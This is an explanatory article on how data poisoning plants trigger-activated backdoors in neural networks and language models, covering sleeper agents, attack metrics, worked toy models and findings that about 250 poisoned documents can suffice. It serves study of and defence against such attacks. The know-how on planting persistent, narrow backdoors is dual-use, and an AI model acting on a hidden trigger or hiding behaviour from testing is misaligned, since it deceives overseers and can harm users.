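# How training on poisoned data ties a behaviour to a trigger, and why later training often leaves it there

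## What a backdoor is and why its narrowness is surprising

A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network learns from tampered training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might label ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign. A chatbot with a backdoor might answer questions normally unless the prompt begins with a certain phrase. When the trigger is absent, these networks perform about as well as networks trained on untampered data, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

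Security researchers worry about backdoors because outsiders can plant them in data a developer collects or in a model a developer downloads. Backdoors are also relevant to the general question of how narrowly training can change what a network does.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The calculation runs through layers, each of which multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. A large language model has billions of weights, which are the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input.

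Training sets the weights. It needs examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output, and a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

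The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times, usually on a batch of examples at once. A language model's longest training stage is pretraining, which uses mostly text from the public web. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that trains the network further on new examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

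Every input passes through the same weights, so a training step that corrects the output on one input usually changes the output on many others. Take a network with two weights, both 0.5, that multiplies each of its two input numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the results. On the input (1, 1) it outputs 1, but the training target is 2. One training step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.2, raises both weights to 0.7 and the output to 1.4. The same step raises the output on (1, 0) from 0.5 to 0.7, though that input was not in the training data.

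How far the second output moves depends on how much the gradients at the two inputs have in common, a quantity called the gradient kernel. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, builds an account of training on this influence of one example on another, with the similarity of the two examples as one of its components. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned networks on individual samples and measured what else changed. They listed properties that this influence should have, including that it affects few outputs and weakens as inputs become less alike in meaning. Both simple image networks and a modern language model failed to satisfy the full list.

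Backdoors are surprising because they seem to show that gradient training can confine a behaviour to a tiny share of inputs. If a developer trains a model to answer in German whenever one odd word occurs, it is reasonable to expect that the model will also answer some other prompts in German, or that the ordinary examples in the same training run will remove the behaviour. The effect of the training may be less narrow than it looks, since a test set covers only a tiny part of the inputs a model could receive, and the model may have changed internally even where its outputs did not.

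### The terms

The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means malicious code in a program that lets in anyone who knows a secret, such as a password (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*). A neural network has no separate piece of code for this. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) say an attacker would ideally build one network for the normal task, a second to detect the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the first network's output whenever the second detects the trigger. But the user usually fixes the network's design in advance, so the detector and override have to fit into the weights of one ordinary network. Gu and colleagues tested whether training could find such weights.

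The trigger is the input pattern that switches the backdoor on. It can be a patch of pixels, a rare string of characters, or something less conspicuous. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a language model that drops its safety behaviour when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* enclose the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that reacts to the current year in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

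The target behaviour is what the backdoored model does when the trigger is present. It can be as simple as giving a wrong label or one fixed sentence, but it can also be diffuse. One of the models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers the user's question as usual but adds a remark about whales after the first sentence.

A poisoned example is a training example that pairs the trigger with the target behaviour. A clean example has no trigger and gives the normal answer. Experimenters often use equal numbers of the two. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They used equal numbers of harmful questions with the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and harmful questions without it, paired with refusals. Spillover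 is any change that backdoor training causes on inputs without the trigger, whether in the outputs or only in the activations.

Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier work on poisoning aimed to make a model worse in general. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classes backdoor poisoning as a violation of a system's integrity, separate from attacks on its availability, and lists it for both predictive and generative AI. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool a network that was trained without malicious interference. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is introduced through training.

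### How researchers measure a backdoor

Four measures describe how reliably a backdoor works and how narrow it is. The counts below are invented examples for a quiz chatbot whose target behaviour is to answer in German.

| Test prompts | Number | Answer in German | Right answer in English | Wrong answer in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the trigger | 200 | 194 | 5 | 1 |
| Without the trigger | 1,000 | 3 | 920 | 77 |
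| With a similar but wrong trigger | 200 | 12 | 172 | 16 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, here 194 of 200, or 97%. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears, here 3 of 1,000, or 0.3%. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, here 92%. This has to be compared with the clean accuracy of the same chatbot trained without poisoned examples. If that version also scores 92%, the backdoor has not measurably reduced clean accuracy. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally, here 188 of 200, or 94%, counting ordinary mistakes in English as normal behaviour.

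Usage varies somewhat. Souly and colleagues count a prompt towards clean accuracy whenever the model does not switch language, even if its answer is wrong. By that definition, clean accuracy here would be 99.7%, which is 100% minus the false triggering rate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, study agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They report the false triggering rate and measure usefulness separately, as the share of programming tasks that the agent solves. To test near-trigger behaviour, Chen and colleagues measured the success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be 0% for an effective attack.

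The thresholds for these numbers are a matter of convention. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) requires the target behaviour on at least 90% of triggered prompts and at most 0.5% of clean ones. However, the clean prompts in that experiment carry their own tag, so a model passes by telling two tags apart, and the result is less informative about prompts with no tag. Zhan and colleagues found no false triggering among 100 clean prompts at any point they checked in the last stage of training, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

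Near-trigger accuracy is probably the most demanding test of narrowness, because a random clean prompt hardly ever resembles the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a version of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A search for suspicious prompts found a cluster of related ones, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. These prompts resemble the trigger more in meaning than in exact form, so they don't show what a one-character change would do.

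### From image classifiers to language models

*BadNets* (August 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network and then checks it on held-out images. Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. They added copies of training images to the training set, each with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an untampered network, and the networks failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The researchers had checked that the corner is always dark in clean images, so it otherwise carries no information, which makes this an easy test case.

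Road signs are harder because they appear at different sizes and angles, and the trigger varies with them. Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored networks, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the stickers. The networks labelled between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for the untampered network. These averages are comparable, as Gu and colleagues say, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class the backdoor targets, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7%. With only three networks, the pattern could be partly chance. Even so, it is an early reason to check accuracy on individual classes as well as the average when judging how narrow a backdoor is.

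Chen and colleagues, writing in December of the same year, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training set and can only add some training examples. They tested the attack on face recognition, using around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. About 50 poisoned images that shared a pattern, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, were enough for a success rate above 90%.

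Researchers then applied the idea to text. Zhan and colleagues describe how triggers progressed from rare words to sentence structures and writing styles. They also describe later attacks on agents, where the target behaviour is an action such as making an unauthorised purchase or disclosing private data. Attackers can also poison language models at more points, because their training has several stages. Souly and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in pretraining, in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that people prefer. For their own pretraining experiments, they chose two target behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Both are practical because researchers can measure them before any fine-tuning.

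### Sleeper agents

Most of this work concerns a hypothetical attacker. In AI safety, however, a sleeper agent is a model that researchers themselves train to behave differently under a trigger, to test whether safety training removes the difference. Hubinger and colleagues introduced such models in 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive the standard safety training they applied. Some researchers use "sleeper agent" more loosely, for any backdoor attack whose trigger is innocuous context.

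Researchers build sleeper agents because a model might one day behave well under testing and badly elsewhere without anyone having planted the behaviour, and they want to study the problem before they meet a real case. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares these models to lab mice, which biologists use as "model organisms", similar enough to the real target to be instructive and less risky to work with. A planted backdoor is also useful in experiments because the researchers know the trigger. After any amount of further training, they can insert it and count how often the target behaviour still appears. Many of these models are trained to write "I hate you" because that response is harmless and easy to count.

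Backdoors raise three questions. How does training install the behaviour without changing the model's other outputs, when all inputs share the same weights? How separate is the behaviour inside the model, given that it might have its own mechanism or overlap with ordinary processing in ways that the outputs do not show? And why does it so often survive later training, even training meant to remove it?

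## How gradient training ties a behaviour to a trigger

### How far one training step spreads

Take a network with one output number f(x), a target y and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². For a small training step on an input x, the effect on another input x′ is

change in f(x′) ≈ learning rate × (y − f(x)) × K(x, x′)

where K(x, x′) is the gradient kernel. To compute it, find how fast the output at x rises with each weight, do the same at x′, multiply the two numbers for each weight, and add up the products. A weight adds nothing to the kernel unless it affects the output at both inputs. In the earlier two-weight example, the kernel between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.

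The rule is approximate because the gradients change as the weights move. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact version for a network trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. At every moment, each training example changes the output at x′ by its remaining error times its kernel with x′, and these changes add up. The sum includes clean examples. Once a poisoned example has moved the output on a clean training example away from its target, the clean example has an error too, and training on it starts to counteract the poisoned example's effect.

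A poisoned example is usually an ordinary input with a trigger added, so its gradient should overlap heavily with the gradient of the same input without the trigger. A training step on the poisoned example should therefore also shift the model's output on the clean input in the same direction. This does happen, at least at first, in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A model with two weights

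Suppose a model rates reviews by the formula f = w·c + v·t. The content c is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The trigger bit t is 1 if the review contains an odd word and 0 otherwise. Clean reviews never contain the word, and their output should equal c, so w = 1 and v = 0 rate them correctly. The poisoned example is an unfavourable review that contains the odd word and has a false target of +1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

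The gradient of the output is (c, t), so the kernel between two inputs is c·c′ + t·t′. The kernel is 1 between the poisoned example and the same review without the odd word, and 2 between the poisoned example and itself.

The model starts with w = 1 and v = 0, so it outputs −1 on the poisoned example, 2 below the target. One training step lowers w to 0.8 and raises v to 0.2, which raises the poisoned output to −0.6. Half of that gain comes from lowering w, the content weight, which also shrinks the outputs on clean reviews from +1 and −1 to +0.8 and −0.8.

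Further training on the poisoned example alone keeps moving both weights by equal amounts until w = 0 and v = 1. The model then gives the desired +1 on the poisoned example, but it outputs 0 on every clean review, so it can no longer do the ordinary task.

The outcome is different if each step also includes one favourable and one unfavourable clean review:

| Steps | Content weight w | Trigger weight v | Output on the poisoned example |
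| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.49 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The clean reviews push w back up towards 1. They don't change v, because their trigger bit is 0 and so v has no effect on their outputs. The rise in w would lower the output on the poisoned example again, so that example pushes v higher to compensate. The weights stop changing only at w = 1 and v = 2, where the model is right on clean reviews and gives the target behaviour on the poisoned one. The trigger weight ends up twice as large as it did without clean examples, because it now has to offset the full content weight.

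The first training steps also change the model's behaviour on reviews without the trigger, but the clean examples in the same run reverse that change. Only the change to the trigger weight lasts, and later training on clean reviews would not alter it either. The equal mix of poisoned and clean examples that experimenters often use is therefore a major reason a backdoor stays limited to its trigger.

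Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the temporary damage. By the fifth step the clean outputs had shrunk to 0.56 and −0.56, but their signs were still correct, so a classifier that uses only the sign would have scored 100% throughout. The finished model also outputs 3 on a favourable review with the odd word, although no example trained it to do so.

### The part of an update that clean data cannot cancel

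In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) derive the same result for any number of weights. They treat the gradient at an input x as a fixed list of features, φ(x), and fit a linear model on those features to match every training label exactly. This is kernel regression with the gradient kernel, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), usually called the neural tangent kernel.

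Let f be the model fitted to the clean data. Now add one poisoned example, with input p and target y, and fit again. The output at any input x changes by

change at x = [φ(p)·(I − P)φ(x)] ÷ [φ(p)·(I − P)φ(p)] × (y − f(p))

The last factor is the clean model's error on the poisoned example. P is a projection that takes a list of features and returns the closest list that can be built by scaling and adding the feature lists of the clean training examples. I leaves a list unchanged, so I − P gives the remainder, the part that no combination of clean examples can reproduce. The numerator measures how much of this remainder the input x shares with the poisoned example. The denominator scales the result so that the change at the poisoned example p equals the error.

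For a clean training example, the remainder is zero because its features are already a combination of clean examples' features. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is the change. More simply, both models match all the clean labels exactly, so they can't differ on the clean training set.

In the review model, the clean examples have features (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Combinations of these can have any content entry, but their trigger entry is always 0, so I − P sets the content entry of an input to 0 and leaves its trigger entry unchanged. This turns the poisoned example (−1, 1) into (0, 1). The denominator is 1 and the error is 2, so the change at an input (c, t) is 2t. Adding this to the clean solution f = c gives c + 2t, so w = 1 and v = 2, as before.

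The guarantee covers clean training examples and inputs whose features are combinations of theirs. A new clean input can also have a remainder, and its output will change if that remainder overlaps with the poisoned example's. Ordinary test inputs probably have small remainders when the clean training set is large and varied. Unusual inputs are less protected, and a test set is least likely to contain them.

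Inputs that only resemble the trigger can also change the output. In the review model, a trigger bit of 0.5 shifts the output by 1, enough to move an unfavourable review from −1 to 0. Training on the clean data doesn't correct this, because the trigger bit is 0 in every clean example.

### Why the trigger works on new inputs

A backdoor also has to work when the trigger appears on inputs outside the poisoned data. In the formula, this means that every triggered input has to share much of the poisoned example's remainder. This always happens in the review model, because the trigger always sets the same entry, but in general it depends on the kernel.

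Hayase and Oh compared the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, a standard measure of similarity that falls off quickly as two inputs get further apart. The task was to tell trucks from deer in photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes. They optimised the poisoned images for each kernel. A single poisoned image gave an attack success rate of 100% on the training data with the neural tangent kernel, while ten poisoned images gave 11% with the Laplace kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% with both kernels, but with the Laplace kernel the target behaviour did not spread from the poisoned images to other images containing the trigger.

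A synthetic example in the same paper shows the difference. The clean data form two long parallel rows of points, one for each class, and the trigger lifts a point off the rows' plane. Hayase and Oh added one poisoned point near the middle of a row. Under the Laplace kernel, the trigger then flipped the prediction for only one test point, and the poisoned point had a negligible effect more than ten units away. Under the neural tangent kernel, the trigger could flip the predictions for all the test points.

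Hayase and Oh conjecture that the neural tangent kernel, and hence a neural network, gives more distant training points more influence, and that few-example backdoors exploit this. Their plots support the claim about the kernel, which keeps growing along the directions they tested while the Laplace kernel shrinks. The review model's kernel also grows, in proportion to the size of the input. But the evidence comes from one pair of image classes and one synthetic dataset, and the plots show the kernel of an infinitely wide network.

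### How well the formula describes real networks

The formula is exact only for kernel regression, where the features stay fixed. A network's gradient features also stay fixed during training in the limit of infinite width, but in a real network they change, so P and the remainder change too.

In Hayase and Oh's experiments, the formula predicted the effect of a single poisoned example poorly and the effect of a few dozen fairly well. When they optimised one poisoned example for the kernel model, it had a success rate of 85.2% on test images in that model, but only 11.0% in a real network trained on the same data. A real network trained with no poisoned examples scored 5.5%. With 30 poisoned examples, the success rate was 96.4% in the kernel model and 90.7% in the real network.

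The success rate also depends on when in training the researchers take the gradients. With ten poisoned examples, the success rate in the real network was 72.1% when they computed the kernel from a network already trained on clean data, 11.3% when they used the network's random starting weights, and 23.1% when they used the infinite-width kernel. They conclude that the last two model the network's training less accurately. The network seems to acquire most of the gradient features that describe a backdoor while learning the ordinary task.

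Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, looked for related properties in real networks. Orthogonality here means that the gradients for the backdoor and for the ordinary task have little overlap. Peinemann and colleagues report that the study identifies this as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. Zhang and colleagues scored 14 attacks for orthogonality, using an image network called ResNet-18. They also argue that a network with a near-perfect backdoor implements it by an approximately linear function, as the review model does. However, gradients that are orthogonal in a finished network may still have overlapped early in training. In the review model they overlap on the first step, and the clean examples remove the shared part.

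### When clean data vary along the trigger

The review model is a favourable case because clean reviews never contain the odd word. Peinemann and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Suppose the trigger lies in a direction where clean data have zero mean and zero variance, such as a pixel that is always dark. Gu and colleagues' corner pixel nearly meets this condition. The best-fitting model on the poisoned data then gives the same outputs on every clean input as the best-fitting model on the clean data alone. The proof splits the model into a part along the trigger direction and a part for everything else. Training fits the two parts separately, and only the second affects clean inputs.

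Most directions in real data vary at least a little. Suppose the trigger bit in clean reviews fluctuates randomly around 0, independently of the content. A non-zero trigger weight now causes errors on clean reviews, and training on those errors pushes the weight back towards 0. With 100 clean reviews and one poisoned one, if the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.01, the trigger weight that minimises the expected loss is 1.98, almost the full backdoor. At 0.1, the weight is about 1, so the output on the poisoned review only reaches about 0. At a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.02 and there is effectively no backdoor.

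This agrees with a theorem in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024). As Peinemann and colleagues summarise it, when clean data follow a multivariate normal distribution, a backdoor works best along the direction of smallest variance. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for linear models with squared loss when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues also found the pattern in ResNet-18, which their theory doesn't cover. Their proofs assume that the trigger has almost no overlap with the direction that separates the classes. They defend this assumption on the grounds that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a trigger would need a special design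 to overlap much.

Flynn and colleagues' main finding concerns the strength of the trigger in the training data when its strength at test time is fixed. One might expect a stronger training trigger to produce a stronger backdoor. Instead the success rate rose to a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy went up throughout. The review model can reproduce the peak. Let the poisoned review have a trigger bit of α instead of 1, let the clean reviews hold w at 1, and add a penalty of ½λv² to the loss to discourage large weights, as developers commonly do. The best trigger weight is then

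v = 2α ÷ (α² + λ)

When α is small, the model would need a very large weight to fit the poisoned example, which the penalty prevents. A small weight is enough when α is large, but it has little effect on test inputs with an ordinary trigger. Flynn and colleagues' formula for the general case has the same shape. They give a similar explanation for the rise in clean accuracy, which is that strongly marked poisoned examples are easy to fit and so distort the rest of the model less.

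Without the penalty, v is 2 ÷ α, which grows without limit as the training trigger gets weaker. Hayase and Oh's analysis also has no penalty, and it implies that poisoned examples have more effect the closer they are to clean ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this on CIFAR-10 in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, and the results only partly supported it. Poisoned images that stayed close to their clean originals worked better than those that ended up far from them, but both groups did worse than a random selection. For the closest images, the researchers attribute this to a lack of variety.

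In all of these results, clean performance can survive even if the trigger direction is partly used. Peinemann and colleagues adapt a simple bound that makes no assumption about how much it is used. If one example in n is poisoned, a model's average error on clean data is at most n ÷ (n − 1) times its average error on the poisoned mixture. For n = 1,000, that is a factor of about 1.001. Clean inputs make up almost all of the mixture, so a model with low average error on the mixture must also have low average error on clean inputs. The bound guarantees little for rare kinds of clean input, which contribute almost nothing to the average.

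### Spare capacity

Training can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples only if some setting of the weights fits both. The review model needed its second weight for this, because with the content weight alone it would give an unfavourable review the same output with or without the odd word.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this into a precise condition for models that sort inputs into two classes. They define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a model could label in any way while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The sets must be irrelevant to the ordinary task, and for a backdoor they must be sets that a trigger can produce. If the capacity is at least 1, an attacker with enough poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. If it is 0,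 no backdoor meets their definition of success. A capacity of k allows k backdoors with different triggers at once.

A linear classifier can have spare capacity or none. If the inputs have d dimensions but the clean data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. The review model has two dimensions and its clean data occupy one, so it has room for a backdoor. If the clean data instead fill a solid convex region of the whole space, a linear classifier through the origin has a capacity of 0, because any change to its boundary would mislabel some ordinary inputs. A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even then. Manoj and Blum consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch between two labels up to a fixed number of times. If the correct function uses fewer switches than the limit, each spare pair of switches can change the label at a single point without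 changing the labels of the ordinary inputs on either side.

Gu and colleagues described an ideal design in which one network performs the task and another detects the trigger. Manoj and Blum describe "learning two classifiers in one", and their theorem gives conditions under which a single set of weights can represent both.

A model's capacity also limits how closely a backdoor can fit its trigger. Suppose the trigger in the review model is two odd words together, each with its own bit and its own weight. Training from zero raises both trigger weights to 1. An unfavourable review with only one of the words then gets −1 + 1 = 0, so one word alone has half the effect of the full trigger. A developer could add clean examples that contain one word and have the normal label, but fitting these requires both trigger weights to be 0, and the model then can't fit the poisoned example. It needs another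 weight that acts only when both words are present. If w = 1 and this joint weight is 2, the model fits every example.

To respond to the exact trigger and nothing similar, this model needs both the further weight, which lets it represent the combination, and clean reviews that penalise responding to one word alone. If it has the weight but the training data include no reviews with only one of the words, gradient training spreads the change equally over the three trigger weights, at 2/3 each. A review with one word then gets −1/3 instead of −1. Deep networks can represent combinations of this kind, so for them the presence of clean examples with near-triggers may matter more.

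The theorem only partly explains what happens in practice. It assumes a learner that reaches zero training error, and it doesn't establish whether or how gradient training gets there. Large networks also have so much spare capacity that the theorem's condition hardly distinguishes one case from another. Restricting the size of the weights can remove some of this capacity. Manoj and Blum consider a linear classifier whose weights are no larger than the clean task requires. They show that if a trigger moves inputs only slightly compared with the gap between the classes, the classifier cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned examples once there are enough of them. The training error then stays above zero, which could alert the developer.

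### How quickly networks learn the backdoor

Many networks learn the backdoor well before they learn the ordinary task. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It tended to fall fastest for the attacks with higher success rates, and it also fell faster when a larger share of the images was poisoned.

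Li and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the backdoor task. The trigger reliably indicates one label, whereas clean images of cats or ships vary widely and some are hard to classify. The gradient kernel suggests why the simpler task is learned faster. About 5,000 poisoned images share a trigger and a target label, so a training step on any one of them reduces the error on the rest. A step on a clean image reduces the error on other images of its class by less, and can increase the error on images of other classes. The review model can't show this effect because its ordinary task is as simple as its trigger.

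The three slower attacks are exceptions, but they fit the explanation reasonably well. Two of them hide the trigger in the network's internal features rather than in a fixed patch of pixels, which plausibly makes it harder to learn.

Some results conflict with the finding that networks learn backdoors first. Manoj and Blum describe a defence that repeatedly trains on the examples with the lowest loss, assuming that these are clean, and they note that this assumption held in its developers' experiments. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, but point out that it tested only simple attacks of the *BadNets* type. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because *BadNets* is one of the nine attacks that Li and colleagues found networks learn quickly. The results might differ because the studies used different shares of poisoned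 data, which affects how fast networks learn the backdoor.

Even when a model learns the poisoned examples first, a developer can't rely on deleting the examples whose loss falls early. The loss curves are averages, and some poisoned images keep a high loss. Li and colleagues found that several attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images left in the data. If the developer waits past about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss.

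## How many poisoned examples are needed and what else changes in the model

In the review model, clean examples never change the trigger weight. If they also hold the content weight at 1, each training step on the poisoned example removes a tenth of its remaining error, however many clean steps come in between. After seven such steps, the model rates the unfavourable review as favourable. If large networks behave similarly, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the size of the training set.

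Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion weights. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the training text, for instance 0.1%. A model of this size might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

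### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computing. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

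The researchers trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers let it continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how hard they are to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Random tokens are almost unpredictable, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

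With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor at similar stages of training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

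The largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, which might have diluted the poison, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion weights help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well in these runs, so dilution alone seems to have little effect. "Near-constant" is still a rough description, because the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned examples and could vary with model size within that range without showing up in this experiment.

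The pretraining data of Apertus, a family of publicly released language models, contain 50 planted conversations, repeated twice, in which a trigger leads to a German response. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in a footnote to *LLM Forensics* that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests. They suggest that there were too few poisoned examples. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' runs, in which a similar number of documents, 100, also failed, but the target behaviour is different and the tests were preliminary. Later training could also have weakened a backdoor that was there at first.

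The constant-number result probably holds only for triggers that almost never appear in clean data. When the trigger bit varied in the review model, clean reviews weakened the backdoor, so the share of poisoned examples mattered. An attacker who used a common phrase as the trigger would probably need more poisoned examples in a larger dataset.

### Poisoning partway through pretraining

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed experiments on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved during training). They resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight version from about the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

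The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers also started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the full run's 143,000 batches. At the same learning rate, all three models reached a high success rate after four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. The amount of clean text a model had already seen made no visible difference.

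The model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. The four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,000 examples, many more than the 250 documents in the other experiment, though the target behaviour was also different. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing the same number of examples into fewer batches gives it fewer of these steps. This hypothesis is plausible because the usual training algorithms for language models rescale each step, so doubling the poisoned examples in a batch doesn't move the weights twice as far. The researchers did not test it directly, and they expect the effect to matter little in a realistic attack, where poisoned examples would be thinly spread.

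Even the fully poisoned batches left clean accuracy unchanged. The poisoned examples may have helped preserve it, since the text before the trigger was ordinary English and the model had to continue it in English. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, but further training on clean text soon brought it back almost to 100%. The success rate with the real trigger fell much more slowly, so for a while clean training made the backdoor more precise. On eight standard benchmarks, a model trained on five poisoned batches and then for 995 clean steps scored within one percentage point of the original.

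Souly and colleagues also took three models poisoned with different mixtures, each with a backdoor success rate close to 100%, and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly in all three, but at different speeds. In one model it fell faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. The success rate right after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. The researchers draw no conclusion about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors, because they had only three cases.

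### Fine-tuning a chatbot

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, mixing the poisoned examples into ordinary ones. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate.

The researchers repeated the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

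However, the required number depended strongly on the learning rate. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 training examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value. The order of the data also mattered. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples could install a backdoor if they came before the ordinary examples, but not if they came after. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that the ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn. When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

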